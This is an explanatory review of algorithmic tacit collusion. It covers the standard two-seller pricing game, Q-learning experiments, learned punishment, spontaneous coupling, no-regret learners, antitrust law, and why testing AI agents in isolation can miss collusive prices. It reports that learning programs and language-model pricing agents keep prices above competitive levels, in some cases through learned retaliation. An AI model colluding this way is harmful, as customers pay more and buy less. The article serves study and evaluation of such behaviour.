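# Algorithmic tacit collusion and the limits of evaluating AI agents in isolation

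## Tacit collusion, the pricing game and the two ways of testing an agent

Algorithmic tacit collusion occurs when pricing programs hold prices above the competitive level even though nobody has agreed to do so and the programs exchange no messages. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let simple learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market, and the programs settled on prices well above the competitive level. Fish and colleagues later found much the same with language models instructed only to pursue long-run profit. The finding was first a problem for antitrust lawyers, but it also matters to anyone who tests AI systems, because testing one agent at a time may miss prices that arise only when two agents interact.

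### Cartels and tacit collusion

The members of a cartel meet or write to each other to agree on a price, and then worry about which of them will cheat. Tacit collusion can lead to the same price without any contact. Each seller keeps its price high because it expects the others to retaliate against a price cut. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a study for the European Commission, point out that the word "collusion" here describes only the outcome, which may resemble a cartel's. They think "tacit coordination" would be a better term for lawyers.

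Competition law mostly catches cartels. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute against price-fixing, requires an agreement, and a firm that merely watches its rivals has not made one. In *Brooke Group Ltd. v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court called tacit collusion a process "not in itself unlawful". This is partly because parallel prices fit a conspiracy no better than they fit firms responding sensibly to the same market, as the Court explained in 2007 in a passage that *Tacit Agreement Under Section 1 of the Sherman Act* (2017) quotes. Tacit collusion is also hard to remedy, because a court can order competitors to stop meeting but can hardly order them to ignore each other's prices.

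Pricing software widens the gap, since there may be no human decision to collude for a prosecutor to find. *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* argues that collusion by programs that choose their own pricing rules does not violate Section 1, and proposes a way to make it unlawful. American enforcers have so far kept to the old rules. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's bulletin *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026), a Justice Department official advised companies in the third quarter of 2026 to know what data go into their pricing tools and where the outputs go. An inquiry into those information flows would find little if two programs shared nothing except a view of each other's public prices.

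The "mostly" is needed because of European law. In its September 2026 guidelines, the European Commission (2026) accepts that several firms can hold a dominant position together through tacit coordination, without any agreement. It acknowledges that it has rarely enforced the law on this basis, but says the growing use of algorithms may lead to more findings of collective dominance. Dominance is lawful in itself, so the authority would still have to show that the firms abused it.

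### The pricing game

Most of the experiments use one small model of a market. Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, call it the standard benchmark of this literature, and *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022) adopts the parameter values of Calvano and colleagues expressly to make results comparable. Two sellers offer similar but not identical products. In each round of the repeated game, both set a price simultaneously, customers respond, and each seller then sees the other's price.

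Each customer buys from seller 1, buys from seller 2, or buys nothing. The share of customers who choose seller $i$ follows what economists call logit demand:

$$q_i=\frac{e^{(a-p_i)/\mu}}{e^{(a-p_1)/\mu}+e^{(a-p_2)/\mu}+e^{a_0/\mu}}$$

and the seller's profit in the round is

$$\pi_i=(p_i-c)\,q_i .$$

Here $p_i$ is the price, $a$ the quality of the product, $c$ the cost of making one unit, and $a_0$ the appeal of buying nothing, called the outside option. $\mu$ measures how different the two products seem to customers. When it is close to zero, even a small price difference sends nearly everyone to the cheaper seller. The standard values are $a=2$, $c=1$, $\mu=0.25$ and $a_0=0$. With these, a price cut of 0.25 multiplies a product's pull on customers by about 2.7, and the last term in the denominator equals 1.

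Two prices serve as landmarks. The Nash price is the price at which no seller gains by changing its own price in a single round, and it is the competitive benchmark throughout this literature. A seller who raises its price earns more on each customer who stays and loses some customers to the rival and some to the outside option. The two effects balance when

$$p-c=\frac{\mu}{1-q}.$$

If both sellers charge 1.473, each product has a pull of $e^{2.108}\approx 8.24$, so each seller's share is $8.24/(8.24+8.24+1)\approx 0.471$. The right-hand side is then $0.25/0.529\approx 0.473$, which equals the margin over cost, so the condition holds. Each seller earns $0.473\times 0.471\approx 0.223$ a round.

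The monopoly price is the price that maximises the sellers' joint profit. A single owner of both products would not mind losing a customer of one to the other, and would count only the customers who give up and buy nothing. The condition becomes

$$p-c=\frac{\mu}{1-2q},$$

and the solution is 1.925. Each seller's share falls to 0.365 and its profit rises to about 0.337. The customers pay for this twice, once in the price and once in lost purchases: the fraction who buy nothing goes from about 6 percent to 27 percent. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) reports the same pair of prices, 1.4729 and 1.9250.

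The Nash and monopoly prices both change with the number of sellers, which is easy to forget when comparing studies. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) calculates that with four sellers and the same parameters, the Nash price falls to 1.33 and the monopoly price rises to 2.05.

Suppose both sellers charge 1.925 and one of them considers cheating for a round. Its best price is about 1.662, which follows from the first of the two conditions above with the rival's price held at 1.925. If the products were identical, its best price would be just below the rival's. The cheat takes 62 percent of all customers and earns about 0.412. The rival earns 0.201, which is less than it would have made under open competition.

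| Situation | Seller 1's price | Seller 2's price | Seller 1's profit | Seller 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge the Nash price | 1.473 | 1.473 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| Both charge the monopoly price | 1.925 | 1.925 | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| Seller 1 undercuts for one round | 1.662 | 1.925 | 0.412 | 0.201 |

In a one-round game, the sellers cannot sustain the monopoly price. Either one earns more by charging less, which gives the other a reason to cut its price too. The only equilibrium is for both to charge 1.473.

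### How patient the sellers must be

Repetition changes this, because a seller can make its future price depend on what the others do today. The simplest such plan is a trigger strategy, in which a seller charges the monopoly price as long as everyone else does, but charges the Nash price forever after any undercut. Whether the threat works depends on how much a seller cares about later rounds. Economists express this with a discount factor $\delta$ between 0 and 1, where a profit of 1 in the next round is worth $\delta$ now.

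A seller who keeps to the monopoly price earns 0.3375 in every round, worth $0.3375/(1-\delta)$ in total. A seller who cheats earns 0.4117 once and 0.2229 in every round afterwards. Writing $\pi^M$, $\pi^D$ and $\pi^N$ for the monopoly, cheating and Nash profits, cheating does not pay if

$$\frac{\pi^M}{1-\delta}\;\ge\;\pi^D+\frac{\delta\,\pi^N}{1-\delta},$$

which rearranges to

$$\delta\;\ge\;\frac{\pi^D-\pi^M}{\pi^D-\pi^N}=\frac{0.4117-0.3375}{0.4117-0.2229}\approx 0.39 .$$

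Calvano and colleagues likewise put the threshold at about 40 percent, which is very low. If the discount factor reflects only an interest rate, the threat fails only when the rate between one price change and the next exceeds 150 percent, and programs can change prices many times a day. Calvano and colleagues set $\delta$ to 0.95 in their baseline simulations, at which loyalty is worth 6.75 and cheating about 4.65.

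The threshold depends on the market. Ivaldi and colleagues show that it is 0.5 for two sellers of identical goods, because a seller who undercuts the other immediately captures every customer. Adding sellers also raises the threshold, and repeating the calculation above for four sellers gives about 0.56. Sellers who aim for a lower price need less patience, so a pair too impatient to sustain the full monopoly price may still keep part of the gain. For example, they can sustain a common price of 1.65, slightly less than halfway from the Nash price to the monopoly price, with a discount factor of only about 0.13.

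A threat also has to be believable. Ivaldi and colleagues require that the punishment cost the cheat enough and that the others still want to carry it out when the time comes. A return to the Nash price meets the second requirement because no seller gains by changing its price alone. Under the European Commission's guidelines, too, the prospect of a return to normal competition can deter cheating, and no proof is needed that anyone threatened or retaliated. Sellers must also be able to see an undercut, and there must be no last round that both know in advance. In a known last round, neither seller can be punished later, so both undercut. The threat then fails in the round before, and so on back to the first round.

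This arithmetic does not predict that sellers will collude. Two sellers who charge 1.473 in every round, whatever happens, are also in equilibrium, and there are equilibria at many prices in between. Ivaldi and colleagues acknowledge that theory can identify an industry's possible equilibria but not which one will emerge. Experiments are needed to find out which one learning programs reach.

### Two indices

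Experimenters need a scale for how far a market has moved from competition. Calvano and colleagues use the profit index,

$$\Delta=\frac{\bar\pi-\pi^N}{\pi^M-\pi^N},$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the sellers' average profit. It is 0 at the Nash price and 1 at full monopoly profit. Other researchers compute the same ratio on prices, and this price index can give a quite different number for the same market. In *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms*, the average price of 1.6461 lies 38 percent of the way from the Nash price to the monopoly price. Two sellers who both charged exactly that would have a profit index of 0.57. The first steps above the Nash price bring in a lot of profit and the last steps before the monopoly price bring in almost none, so between the two landmarks the profit index runs ahead.

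Above the monopoly price, the price index keeps rising while the profit index falls. If both sellers charge 2.40, the price index is about 2.05, but the profit index is −0.19 because so many customers have left. A negative profit index can therefore mean that prices are very low or very high. Small positive values also need careful interpretation, because Calvano and colleagues allow only 15 evenly spaced prices, none of which is exactly the Nash price. Two sellers charging the nearest price above it already have a profit index of about 0.12.

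Neither index shows why prices are high. A supracompetitive price is any price above the Nash price, whatever caused it. Many economists, including Calvano and colleagues, use "collusion" only for high prices sustained by a scheme of reward and punishment. They do this to exclude sellers who have failed to learn that a lower price would earn more.

### Testing one agent or a group

An isolated evaluation tests one agent or model against fixed tasks, prompts or scripted counterparts. In the pricing literature, Fish and colleagues ran such a test before letting language models compete. They had each candidate model price a product with no competitor, and reasonably assumed that a model unable to price as a monopolist would reveal little as a duopolist. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) followed the same procedure with cheaper models, and DeepSeek-V3 failed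 while DeepSeek-V3.1 passed. The result of such a test describes one model, in this case whether it can find a profitable price.

A population-level evaluation tests a group of interacting agents and measures a property of the group, such as the average price in a market or its profit index, so the choice of agents is part of the test. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) describes a design in which learning programs and language models are drawn in pairs to play the two-seller game above. If a policy is drawn with itself or with the partner it trained alongside, the experimenters draw again, so that a high price cannot result from the two policies being identical or having adapted to each other in training.

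The pricing game shows why the two kinds of test can give different results. A seller's policy is the rule that sets its next price from the history of past prices. Both sellers' policies shape that history, so the price a seller ends up charging and the profit it earns depend on both. The trigger strategy, for example, charges 1.925 in every round when paired with a copy of itself, and the profit index is 1. When paired with a seller who always charges 1.473, it earns only about 0.118 in the first round and then charges 1.473 for good. The profit index is 0 from the second round on, and a tester who saw only this pairing would take both sellers for ordinary competitors.

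The trigger seller is the same in both markets. A tester who knew its full policy, and the full policy of every seller it would meet, could calculate both prices. Testers don't know the full policies of learning programs and language models, so they have to find out empirically how much a test of one seller reveals about the price a group will reach.

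## How independent learning programs arrive at high prices

A learning program starts without a useful pricing policy and builds one from experience. In most of the experiments the program is a Q-learner, which uses trial and error to fill in a table of the estimated long-run value of each action in each situation. Real firms probably do not price this way. Klein (2018), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, calls his use of Q-learning a proof of concept and thinks it unlikely that any firm relies on it alone. Q-learning appeals to researchers because a few parameters describe it completely. Calvano and colleagues add that it has the same basic architecture as the far more powerful programs that mastered Go and chess.

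### How Q-learning works

In the pricing game, the situation, or state, is the pair of prices that the two sellers charged in the last round. Calvano and colleagues allow 15 prices, from 1.43 to 1.97, so there are 225 possible states. Each seller's table has a row for every state and a column for every price, which makes 3,375 cells. Each cell holds a Q-value, the current estimate of the discounted profit from charging that price in that state and the best available prices from then on.

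After each round the program revises a single cell, the one for the state it was in and the price it charged:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,p)=(1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,p)+\alpha\Big[\pi+\delta\max_{p'}Q_{\text{old}}(s',p')\Big]$$

Here $s$ is the old state, $p$ the price, $\pi$ the profit just earned and $s'$ the new state. The bracket is a new estimate of the cell's value, equal to this round's profit plus the discounted value of the best cell in the row for $s'$. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the cell moves towards that estimate, from 0, where it doesn't change, to 1, where the estimate replaces the old value.

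Calvano and colleagues set each price's starting value in the table to the profit a seller would earn by charging that price forever against a rival who picks prices at random. Every row therefore starts out the same. The price of 1.58 has the highest value, 6.278, and the price of 1.78 has a value of 5.592.

Suppose that early in the learning both sellers charged 1.78 last round and happen to charge it again. Seller 1 earns 0.322, and the new state is the same pair of prices, where the best cell still stands at 6.278. With $\alpha=0.15$ and $\delta=0.95$, the cell for 1.78 becomes

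$$0.85\times 5.592+0.15\times(0.322+0.95\times 6.278)=0.85\times 5.592+0.15\times 6.286\approx 5.696 .$$

That is a rise of about 0.1, and the value for 1.58 is still much higher. If every visit had the same result and the other cells did not change, the value for 1.78 would overtake the value for 1.58 at the 28th update. But if the rival charges 1.58 instead, seller 1 earns only 0.217, the bracket comes to 6.181, and the value for 1.78 would never overtake the value for 1.58, however many times this was repeated.

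A program that always charged the price with the highest value would never find out much about the others. Q-learners therefore explore. In round $t$, with probability

$$\varepsilon_t=e^{-\beta t},$$

the program ignores its table and picks one of the 15 prices at random. Otherwise it charges the price with the highest value, which computer scientists call the greedy choice. The parameter $\beta$ sets how fast exploration fades. At $\beta=4\times10^{-6}$, the value in the experiment that Calvano and colleagues examine most closely, the program still picks at random 67 percent of the time after 100,000 rounds, 14 percent after 500,000 and 2 percent after a million. Random choice alone then takes it to each cell about 20 times, enough to reduce the weight of the starting value to about 3 percent.

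### Why the guarantee fails with two learners

A single Q-learning program provably converges to the best policy if profits and the next state depend in a fixed way on the current state and price, and if the program keeps trying every price in every state while its exploration fades. This result still holds when a rival follows a fixed pricing rule and, as Klein notes, a lone Q-learner will find the best reply to such a rival.

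The theorem does not cover a rival who is also learning. In the example above, the fresh estimate for 1.78 was 6.286 or 6.181 depending on the rival's price in the same state, and that price changes whenever the rival's own table does. Each cell therefore mixes estimates made against the rival's current policy with estimates made against policies it abandoned long ago. The rival's random trials add noise. Klein describes the result as a moving target, since each seller's best reply changes while the seller is still learning it.

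Nobody has proved in general that two Q-learners will converge, let alone to best replies to each other. *A Theoretical Analysis of Cooperative Behavior in Multi-Agent Q-learning* (Waltman and Kaymak, 2006) showed that in a repeated prisoner's dilemma they may end up in behaviour that is not a Nash equilibrium. *Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2025) proved that high prices can become permanent once exploration ends, and that learning reaches this point with positive probability. The same argument applies to the competitive price, so which of the two prices becomes permanent depends on chance events during exploration.

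den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, give the clearest account of how the learning unfolds. At first the rival picks almost every price at random, so nothing a seller does today affects what the rival does tomorrow. The best policy is to charge 1.58 in every state, and there is no retaliation to learn about. Only when exploration has faded do the rival's prices begin to depend on last round's prices, and only then can a price cut have consequences that show up in the table.

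To see this in detail, they reduced the game to two prices, Nash and monopoly, and listed every pair of policies. With exploration fading at $\beta=10^{-4}$, the only equilibrium before round 6,633 is for both sellers to always charge the Nash price. The trigger strategy then becomes an equilibrium too. From round 12,308 there is a third, in which each seller charges the monopoly price if both charged the same price in the previous round and the Nash price otherwise. Of 1,000 runs, 41 percent ended in this third equilibrium. Another 53 percent ended in pairs of policies that are not equilibria, although many of those may also have high prices.

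### Quantity-setters and learners without memory

Economists and computer scientists had set Q-learners against each other well before 2020. The best-known early study is Waltman and Kaymak's *Q-learning agents in a Cournot oligopoly model* (2008). In a Cournot market, firms choose how much to produce and total output determines the price, so a firm can raise the price by producing less. According to *A Critique of Reinforcement-Learning Approaches to Collusion in Oligopoly* (Pai, Ramaswamy and Victoria, 2025), Waltman and Kaymak varied the number of firms, how fast the firms learned, how much they valued future profits and whether they remembered past quantities. In every setting, average profits were between the Nash and monopoly levels.

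This held even for firms with no memory. Such firms cannot respond to a rival's past behaviour, so they cannot retaliate, and trigger strategies cannot explain the result. Waltman and Kaymak considered this a strength of Q-learning, because few other learning models can explain collusion without punishment. Calvano and colleagues disagree. They point out that output fell even further when the firms were short-sighted and had no memory, which looks more like a failure to learn what is profitable than like collusion. In their own price-setting market, sellers without memory ended up only slightly above the level that the coarse price grid produces by itself.

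Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, partly reconcile these results. They study games in which the cheaper seller takes the whole market, and prove that with enough exploration memoryless Q-learners end at the Nash price. The time this takes grows faster than exponentially as the discount factor rises. A supracompetitive price can therefore be a temporary stage of learning that outlasts the experiment, and an experimenter who stopped after a reasonable time would report it as the outcome.

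### The 2020 experiment

Calvano and colleagues wanted to know how high prices went and what policies produced them. They used the market described earlier, with two sellers that each had one round of memory, and tested every combination of 100 values of $\alpha$ (from 0.025 to 0.25) and 100 values of $\beta$ (up to $2\times10^{-5}$). They ran 1,000 sessions for each of the 10,000 combinations. A session ended when both sellers' greedy prices in all 225 states had stayed the same for 100,000 consecutive rounds, or after a billion rounds if that never happened. Nearly all sessions met the first condition.

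Across the grid, the average profit index was between 0.70 and 0.90. At the combination examined most closely, $\alpha=0.15$ and $\beta=4\times10^{-6}$, it was 0.85. In 28 percent of sessions at that combination, both sellers settled on the same constant price, and in 37 percent they settled on two different constant prices. The rest ended in cycles, most of them alternating between two pairs of prices.

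To test whether the sellers were simply missing a chance to earn more, Calvano and colleagues froze one seller's finished policy, calculated the best possible reply to it, and compared this with what the other seller had learned. In about half of the sessions, each policy was a best reply to the other along the path that prices took. Over all sessions, sellers lost an average of 0.2 percent of profit by not playing the best reply. The profit index was no lower in the sessions that reached equilibrium, so failed learning in the other half cannot explain the high average. In states that the sellers never visited, their policies were seldom fully optimal.

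As a second check, Calvano and colleagues made collusion irrational by lowering the discount factor. At 0.35, just below the threshold at which the trigger strategy can sustain the monopoly price, the profit index dropped to 0.16. Contrary to theory, it rose slightly at still lower discount factors. The researchers suspect that a lower discount factor also makes the program replace old information too quickly.

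Adding sellers reduced the index, but less than experiments with human subjects had suggested it might. Part of the decline may be an artefact. The table grows from 3,375 cells with two sellers to about 50,000 with three and over 750,000 with four, and exploration faded at the same rate in all three cases. When Calvano and colleagues adjusted the exploration and the learning rate for three sellers, the index rose from 0.64 to nearly 0.75. Their other variations also lowered it without bringing it near zero:

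| Market in Calvano and colleagues' simulations | Profit index |
|---|---|
| Two sellers, baseline | 0.85 |
| Three sellers | 0.64 |
| Four sellers | 0.56 |
| One seller's unit cost halved | 0.76 |
| Random shocks to demand, larger size | 0.70 |
| Identical products | above 0.77 |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 0.70 |
| Price grid extended down to just below cost | above 0.60 |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | below 0.60 |

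In the last case, which did the most damage, the sellers played best replies to each other in fewer than 10 percent of sessions, and a price cut was profitable in a sizeable fraction of sessions. When the sellers' costs differed, they still coordinated, but the less efficient seller took a disproportionate share of the gain.

The table omits differences between sellers that would exist in real markets. In the main experiments, both sellers use the same learning rate and exploration schedule and start learning in the same round. Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025), in *Beyond Human Intervention*, gave the sellers different settings and found it difficult to reach an outcome in which all of them earned supracompetitive profits. *Artificial Collusion*, the version of den Boer and colleagues' paper published in *Management Science*, goes further and argues that so much synchronisation suggests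 the need for an explicit cartel agreement, which would make this an ordinary antitrust case rather than tacit collusion.

### The forced deviation

The best-known result in the paper comes from a test called a forced deviation, which Calvano and colleagues ran after learning had finished. They made one seller cut its price for a single round, to the level that would earn it the most in that round, and then let both sellers follow their learned policies again.

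The rival cut its own price in the next round. Both prices then climbed back, in most cases reaching the old level after five to seven rounds. In sessions where both sellers had been charging 1.78, the rival cut its price by about 13 percent, to roughly 1.54, whether the forced cut had been large or small. The seller that had made the forced cut charged slightly more than its rival in that round. By the time prices recovered, it had lost 3 to 4 percent of its discounted profit compared with leaving its price alone. More than 95 percent of these forced cuts were unprofitable.

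After a small forced price cut, both sellers cut their prices further before recovering. Calvano and colleagues argue that this would be strange in a system simply returning to stable prices after a disturbance but natural in a punishment, though critics dispute that it is one. It is not the trigger strategy, which never appeared in their experiments. While both sellers were still exploring, one would soon have undercut the other by accident, and a trigger strategy would then have kept both at low prices permanently, so the policies that survived were ones that could return to high prices after an accidental cut.

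### Sellers who take turns

Calvano and colleagues assume that both sellers set their prices at the same time. Klein thought this unlikely for real pricing software and had the sellers take turns, so that each price stands for two rounds while the rival responds. Each seller bases its price only on the rival's current price. The products are identical, the cheaper seller gets all the customers, and production costs nothing. Prices run from 0 to 1, and the monopoly price is 0.5.

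The update rule changes slightly to fit this setup. After setting a price, a seller adds its profit in the round before the rival replies, its profit in the round after, and the discounted value of its best next move.

With seven possible prices and 500,000 rounds of learning, 667 of 1,000 runs ended in what Klein calls a collusive equilibrium, in which profits are above the competitive benchmark and each policy is a best reply to the other. This benchmark is demanding because it is the profit from the most competitive price cycle that theory predicts for sellers who take turns, which is well above the profit from pricing near cost. In 241 of the 667 runs, the sellers had reached the monopoly price. Klein repeated the forced deviation on those 241 runs, and prices fell for a few rounds and then returned to the monopoly level. In each run the price jumped back in a single step, but the jumps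 came at different times, so the average across runs shows a gradual recovery.

With a finer grid of 25 possible prices, almost no run ended in an equilibrium. The sellers undercut each other step by step until one raised its price sharply, and then the undercutting began again. The same seller always bore the cost of raising the price, while the other waited and earned more. Average profits still stayed above the competitive benchmark. High prices can therefore persist even when a rule change removes the equilibrium that supported them, and a profit index alone would barely show the difference.

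### The objection about time

This learning is extremely slow. In the main experiment of Calvano and colleagues, policies settled after about 400,000 rounds when exploration was limited and after several million when it was extensive. The average was 850,000 at the middle of their parameter range. If sellers changed prices once a minute, 850,000 rounds would take more than a year and a half, and sellers would set most of their prices at random in the first few weeks. Real sellers would be unlikely to accept such a long wait or so many random prices.

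den Boer and colleagues sharpen the point using the sellers' own discount factor. At 0.95 per round, everything a seller earns after round 165 contributes less than 0.1 percent of the total value it is supposed to be maximising. Collusion that arrives after several hundred thousand rounds is worth practically nothing to it. Within those first 165 rounds the program makes, on average, fewer than one choice that isn't random.

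Random pricing earns 0.280 a round in this market, compared with the Nash profit of 0.223, which gives it a profit index of about 0.5. Den Boer and colleagues attribute this to the price grid, most of which lies above the Nash price. On a grid centred on the Nash price, random pricing earns 0.172, less than the Nash profit.

Calvano and colleagues anticipated this difficulty and devoted a section of their paper to it. They note that profits start to rise above the competitive baseline long before the policies settle, and that in financial markets millions of rounds could pass in days or even hours. Programs that revise many neighbouring cells at once should learn faster than Q-learning, which was slow by design. Firms would also presumably train a pricing program in a simulator before using it with customers. They concede that the time scale remains an open issue.

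The first of these replies does not meet the objection, because "long before" is still long after round 165. But a discount factor of 0.95 is unrealistic when rounds last a minute, since no firm discounts its profits by 5 percent a minute. A realistic value would be very close to 1, and late profits would then count. Den Boer and colleagues also tried a discount factor of 0.999975, which extends the relevant horizon to just over 400,000 rounds. Q-learning works poorly with values so close to 1, however, and in their two-price game the share of runs that ended in a collusive equilibrium fell towards zero.

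The objection is strong against a Q-learner that starts from nothing in a live market, but much weaker against a program already trained in a simulator, where mistakes lose no money. This holds only if what the program learned still works against a seller it did not train with. When Calvano and colleagues gave their trained sellers new partners, most of the extra profit vanished at first, then largely came back in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

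## What keeps the prices up: threats, coupled learning or missing exploration

Researchers agree that Q-learners in the pricing game usually end up charging more than the Nash price, but they disagree about why. Calvano and colleagues think each program has learned that a price cut brings retaliation. Others think the programs never learned what a price cut would earn, or that high prices don't require retaliation. Customers pay the same in each case, which is why some of the literature calls any supracompetitive price collusive, as *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) points out. But the explanations differ on what would bring prices down and what a tester should look for.

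### Learned punishment

A Q-learner can acquire a threat without planning. Suppose both sellers charge 1.78 and earn 0.322 a round. A seller's best one-round cut is to about 1.60, which earns it 0.354, a gain of about 0.03. If the rival's greedy price after that cut is 1.54, and the first seller also charges about 1.54, each earns only 0.250 in the next round. The first seller loses 0.07 in that round, more than twice what it gained, and prices take several more rounds to recover.

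When the update rule revises the cell for the price cut, the new estimate includes the discounted value of the row the cut leads to. The lower profits in a price war reduce that row's value, so the cell's value falls below that of the cell for 1.78, and the greedy choice is to keep that price. For this to happen, the program must have tried the cut often enough while the rival was already responding to it.

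The main evidence for this account is the forced deviation, which *Tacit Algorithmic Collusion* (Schildknecht, 2026) replicated with open-source code. Calvano and colleagues also found that, across their grid of learning parameters, the profit index was higher where the rival responded more harshly to a price cut (correlation 0.76). We would expect this if punishment held prices up, but a third factor, such as more thorough learning, could increase both.

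In *Algorithmic collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that learning programs sometimes reach supracompetitive prices in markets where collusion is impossible by design. They call this spurious collusion, and think that whether it occurs depends on how quickly and in what way the programs explore. In *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2021) had distinguished programs that explore at random from programs that explore mechanically, and maintained that random exploration produces genuine collusion. One mechanical method is to start every value in the program's table impossibly high, so that the program tries one price after another as each turns out to be worth less than its starting value.

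### Spontaneous coupling

Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, show how two programs can cooperate without any memory of what the other did. Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma in which two players each have two dollars, which they either keep or invest in a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor $g$ between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. With $g=1.8$, each player gets 3.60 dollars if both invest and 2.00 if both keep their money. If only one invests, the investor gets 1.80 and the other player 3.80. Each player therefore does better by keeping the money, whatever the other does.

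Each player is a Q-learner with just two values, one for investing and one for keeping. It picks an action at random in 10 percent of rounds, so it takes the lower-valued action in 5 percent of rounds.

Suppose both players are investing. Each invests in 95 percent of rounds, usually earns 3.60, and updates its value for investing. In the other 5 percent it tries keeping, which usually pays 3.80 because the other player is still investing. The value for keeping therefore rises slowly until it exceeds the value for investing, and one player switches. The other now gets only 1.80 for investing and soon switches too.

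Now both earn 2.00, and the value for keeping falls quickly because they update it in 95 percent of rounds. They rarely update the value for investing, so it stays close to where it was when both invested. The value for keeping soon drops below it, and both players go back to investing.

Each program in effect compares what investing earned when the other invested with what keeping earns when the other keeps. The programs explore independently, but their estimates rise and fall together because each program's payoff depends on both actions. Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. Neither program can punish the other, because neither has a record of the previous round.

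How often the programs explore decides whether this can last. For players with identical starting values, and in an approximation that treats time as continuous, Banchio and Mantegazza prove that cooperation can persist only if the share of random choices is below

$$1-\sqrt{\frac{2-g}{g}} .$$

The limit is 67 percent at $g=1.8$ and 18 percent at $g=1.2$. Below it, the outcome depends on the starting values. When cooperation persists with $g=1.8$ and 10 percent random choices, the formula implies that investing is the players' preferred action 99 percent of the time. Programs that update the values of all their actions at the same speed escape the trap, because their value for investing stays up to date.

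Banchio and Mantegazza prove that coupling can also sustain supracompetitive prices among sellers, and that it can lead bidders in online auctions to divide the keywords between them. Coupling explains the results in Calvano and colleagues' market less convincingly. Sellers without memory in that market ended up only slightly above the level that the price grid alone produces, so most of the 0.85 profit index must depend on sellers being able to see last round's prices.

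### Price cuts that nobody tries

A program can also get stuck at a high price by itself. A cell that it no longer visits keeps its last estimate, even if that estimate is wrong. If the program tried a price cut a few times early on, when the rival was charging very little, the cell for that cut has a low value. Once exploration has faded, the program never tries the cut again, so it doesn't discover that the cut would now raise its profit.

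*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) summarises two results that fit this account. In experiments by Abada and Lambin, programs that stored too little information to encode a threat reached supracompetitive prices only when their ability to explore was limited. Hansen, Misra and Pai found an extreme case in which two identical programs with no randomness try each price cut in the same round, so neither ever sees what it would gain by undercutting the other.

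Asker, Fershtman and Pakes studied which cells a program updates. An ordinary Q-learner learns only from the price it charged. If both sellers charge 1.925, it records a profit of 0.337. A program with what they call synchronous updating also calculates what every other price would have earned against the same rival price. It therefore records that 1.662 would have earned 0.412, which favors undercutting even if the program has never tried it. den Boer and colleagues report that synchronous updating led to competitive prices in these experiments. According to Pai and colleagues, ordinary updating led to supracompetitive prices even where no collusive mechanism was feasible.

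This result shows that changing the learning rule can remove high prices without changing the market. It shows less about patient sellers. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) notes that the result concerns sellers who care only about the current round, whom no threat of later punishment could have deterred. Synchronous updating also requires a seller to know how many customers it would have had at prices it did not charge.

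Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested the role of exploration by giving Q-learners the same two million rounds on finer and finer price grids. The price index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.33 with 50 and 0.24 with 100. They take this as support for the idea that coordination needs enough visits to each state.

The last figure may simply reflect the sellers' starting values. A price index of 0.24 corresponds to 1.58, the price with the highest value in Calvano and colleagues' starting table. With 100 prices, the table has a million cells, so two million rounds allow about two updates per cell, and almost every pair ended at the same level. If the sellers started from that table, they probably charged this supracompetitive price after learning almost nothing.

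### High prices when one seller has no regret

Economists have usually assumed that high prices come either from threats or from a failure to optimise. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found a case that fits neither description. It involves a class of learning algorithms that computer scientists define by their regret, which is the difference between what the best single price would have earned against the rival's actual prices and what the seller did earn:

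$$R_T=\max_{p}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\pi(p,r_t)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\pi(p_t,r_t).$$

Here $p_t$ is the seller's price in round $t$, $r_t$ is the rival's price, and $\pi$ is the seller's profit. If both sellers charge the monopoly price of 1.925 for ten rounds, each earns about 3.37 in total. Either seller would have earned about 4.12 by charging 1.662 in every round while the rival still charged 1.925, so each seller's regret is about 0.74. A no-regret algorithm is one whose regret per round shrinks to zero over time, whatever the rival does.

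Swap regret, also called calibrated regret, is a stricter measure. For each price the seller charged, it compares the seller's profit with what other prices would have earned in those same rounds.

Both measures ignore retaliation because they hold the rival's prices fixed. Two sellers who stay at the monopoly price for fear of a price war therefore have high regret. This might suggest that no-regret algorithms would rule out high prices altogether.

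Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that high prices do not require threats. In their simplest market, the cheaper seller gets all the customers, production costs nothing, and total demand is fixed. Prices can go up to 1, the monopoly price, while the competitive price is close to zero. One seller, the learner, commits to a no-regret algorithm. The other, the optimiser, then chooses its own policy. This policy can simply draw every price from the same probability distribution, which cannot be a threat because it ignores everything the learner does.

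The optimiser can keep prices high by choosing its price at random. It charges 1 in 37 percent of rounds. In the others it charges between 0.37 and 1, with the odds set so that its price exceeds any given $p$ in that range with probability $0.37/p$. If the learner charges $p$, it wins the customers with probability $0.37/p$ and so earns 0.37 on average, whichever $p$ it chooses. A slight change to these odds then makes a price just under 1 the learner's best choice, and a no-regret algorithm will end up charging close to that in nearly every round. The optimiser makes the sale whenever its price is lower, and it also earns about 0.37. Customers pay 0.74 on average, or $2/e$, the figure that Arunachaleswaran and colleagues support with numerical evidence.

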